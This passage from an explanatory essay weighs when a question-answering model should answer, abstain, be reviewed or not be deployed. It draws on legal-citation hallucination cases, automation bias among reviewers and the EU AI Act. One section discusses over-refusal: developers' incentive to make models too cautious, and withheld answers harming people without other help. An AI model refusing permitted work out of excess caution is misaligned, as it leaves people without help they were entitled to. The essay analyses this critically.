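| Abstain when doubtful | 7,960 | 40 | 7,520 | 7,160 | −32,440 |
| Review every answer | 9,950 | 50 | 7,900 | 7,450 | −42,050 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer everything. When the harm is 10 times the benefit, review is the best option and abstention is a close second. When it is 1,000 times the benefit, the company should not deploy the model, and letting it answer everything is by far the worst option.

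Answering everything is the best option when L is below about 3.4, review is best from there to 39, and abstention is best from 39 to 189. Above 189, the harm from even the 40 errors among the confident answers exceeds the value of all the right answers.

The legal cases give an idea of realistic values. If a right answer saves a lawyer an hour worth $300, the median payment of $3,000 is 10 times the value of that hour. The payments in the Oregon case are about 370 times its value, not counting the client's lost claim.

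At L = 1,000, an answer is worth giving only if it is about 99.9% likely to be right. The model's confident answers are right 99.5% of the time, so it should abstain on those too. A better model could pass this threshold, but by the rule of three, showing that it had would take about 3,000 test questions without an error.

The company can also combine two of the options by sending only the 2,000 doubtful answers to reviewers. This leaves 86 errors, 36 more than reviewing everything, but requires 8,000 fewer reviews. It scores 9,428 at L = 1 and 8,654 at L = 10, better than any of the four options. At L = 1,000, its score is still far below zero. The combination also depends on the model being unsure about the questions it gets wrong, because reviewers don't see its confident errors.

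### Reviewers who trust the model

Reviewers may catch far fewer than 90% of the errors, because seeing a suggested answer changes their judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

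This was a small experiment with planted errors, and checking a citation is easier than reading a mammogram. But expertise evidently reduces over-reliance without removing it.

If the company's reviewers catch only half of the errors, 250 remain. The score for reviewing everything at L = 10 then falls from 7,450 to 5,250, well below the score for abstaining. At that penalty, reviewing everything scores higher than abstaining only if reviewers catch at least 85% of the errors. At L = 1,000, they would have to catch more than 98% for reviewing everything to score higher than not deploying the model.

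Over-reliance can also make improvements to the model help less than expected. Suppose a new version makes 50 errors instead of 500. Reviewers now see one error in 200 answers instead of one in 20, so they pay less attention and catch only 40% of the errors. The number of errors they miss falls only from 50 to 30, even though the model makes a tenth as many.

A company can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the answers that reviewers see. It can also make reviewers open the source before they read the model's answer, which takes longer but gives them something to compare the answer with. Without a measured catch rate, a company knows little about how many errors remain, even if a human checks every answer. The second lawyer in Oregon shared responsibility for briefs that he said he had not reviewed.

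### The cost of refusing to answer

Abstaining on the 2,000 doubtful questions prevents 460 errors but also withholds 1,540 right answers. The calculation treats these refusals as doing little harm because it assumes people can get an answer elsewhere.

That isn't true for everyone. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no other source of legal advice, and people without lawyers make up most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. For them, a refusal could mean missing a deadline or giving up a valid claim. If the penalty for each abstention were 2 points instead of 0.2, abstaining would score 3,560 at L = 10, below the 4,500 for answering everything.

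The harm from a wrong answer is also easier to see than the harm from a missing one. A court can identify the person who cited an invented case in a filing, but nobody keeps a database of people who needed an answer and didn't get one. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to make a model too cautious, just as one worried about accuracy rankings has a reason to make it guess.

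A model can respond carefully without refusing. It can give the part of the answer it has high confidence in, mark the part that is uncertain and include where the user can check it. A person asking about a court deadline would be better off with the name of the relevant rule and a warning that local rules vary than with a refusal or an invented date.

### A better average or a guaranteed floor

One view is that people should use a model whenever it does better on average than the available alternative, even if it sometimes fails badly. The main argument for this view is that the alternative fails too. Suppose the company's staff answer the 10,000 queries themselves and get 800 wrong. At L = 1,000 their score is −790,800, compared with −490,500 for the model. Not deploying the model then leads to 300 more errors, even though that option looked safest in the earlier table.

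If staff answer the questions on which the model abstains, the result could be better still. At the same 8% error rate, staff would get 160 of the 2,000 doubtful questions wrong and the model would get 40 of the others wrong, for a total of 200 errors. Staff would probably do somewhat worse on the harder questions, but they would have to get 760 of them wrong for the total to reach the 800 errors they would make without the model.

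Error counts can still mislead, because some errors are much worse than others. If each of the staff's 800 errors does 10 points of harm, the total is 8,000. If 495 of the model's 500 errors do 10 points of harm each and the other five do 10,000 each, the total is 54,950. The model makes fewer errors but does almost seven times as much harm. A supporter of the average view can accept this and compare average harm instead of average accuracy, though the rare errors that matter most are also the hardest to measure before deployment.

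The opposing view is that, for some uses, a system must meet a minimum standard in every case or for every person, whatever its average performance. The strongest reason is that the people harmed are often not the people who benefit. The Munich publisher gained nothing from accurate overviews about other companies. Adding up everyone's gains and losses allows benefits to others to justify the damage to its reputation, even though it never agreed to that trade.

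A model can also repeat one error many times. If a thousand people each ask a different lawyer the same question, the lawyers' mistakes will probably differ, but a single model may give everyone the same wrong answer. The harm can reach people who never learn of it. Yin found that invented references in scientific papers disproportionately credit already prominent scholars and male scholars.

Requiring a guaranteed minimum level of performance also has problems. No finite test can rule out failure, so strictly applying this requirement would exclude every general-purpose model, including ones that would save lives. People also don't apply this standard to doctors or lawyers, who make serious mistakes too.

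A guarantee is more realistic when it covers a narrow failure and ordinary software enforces it. For example, a program can look up every case cited in a brief before it leaves the office and block any that aren't in a legal database. This would stop almost all citations to nonexistent cases, but it would also occasionally block a real case that is missing from the database. Somebody would still have to check that the real cases support the argument.

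Average performance is a reasonable standard when the user is the one who benefits from right answers and is harmed by wrong ones, and can undo a mistake, as with a programmer who tests suggested code. The case for a minimum standard for worst-case performance is much stronger when the harm falls on someone else or is permanent. Most disputed uses lie in between. If a welfare office uses a model to help decide on penalties, a lower average error rate would help many claimants, but a person who loses their rent money because of a false statement needs a way to get the decision corrected quickly.

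### What the rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Earlier versions ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

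A ranking doesn't give L, so a company that builds a product on the model still has to decide how costly an error is.

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical accuracy threshold either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a system's output.

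Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It generally doesn't include tools that help lawyers write briefs.

These duties don't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

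The Act would have done little for the Munich publisher in any case. The court found that, beyond any other remedies they had, the Act offered people in the publisher's position only the option of complaining to a regulator. The publisher won its injunction under general German civil law, which protects a company's reputation against false statements of fact whether a person or a program wrote them.
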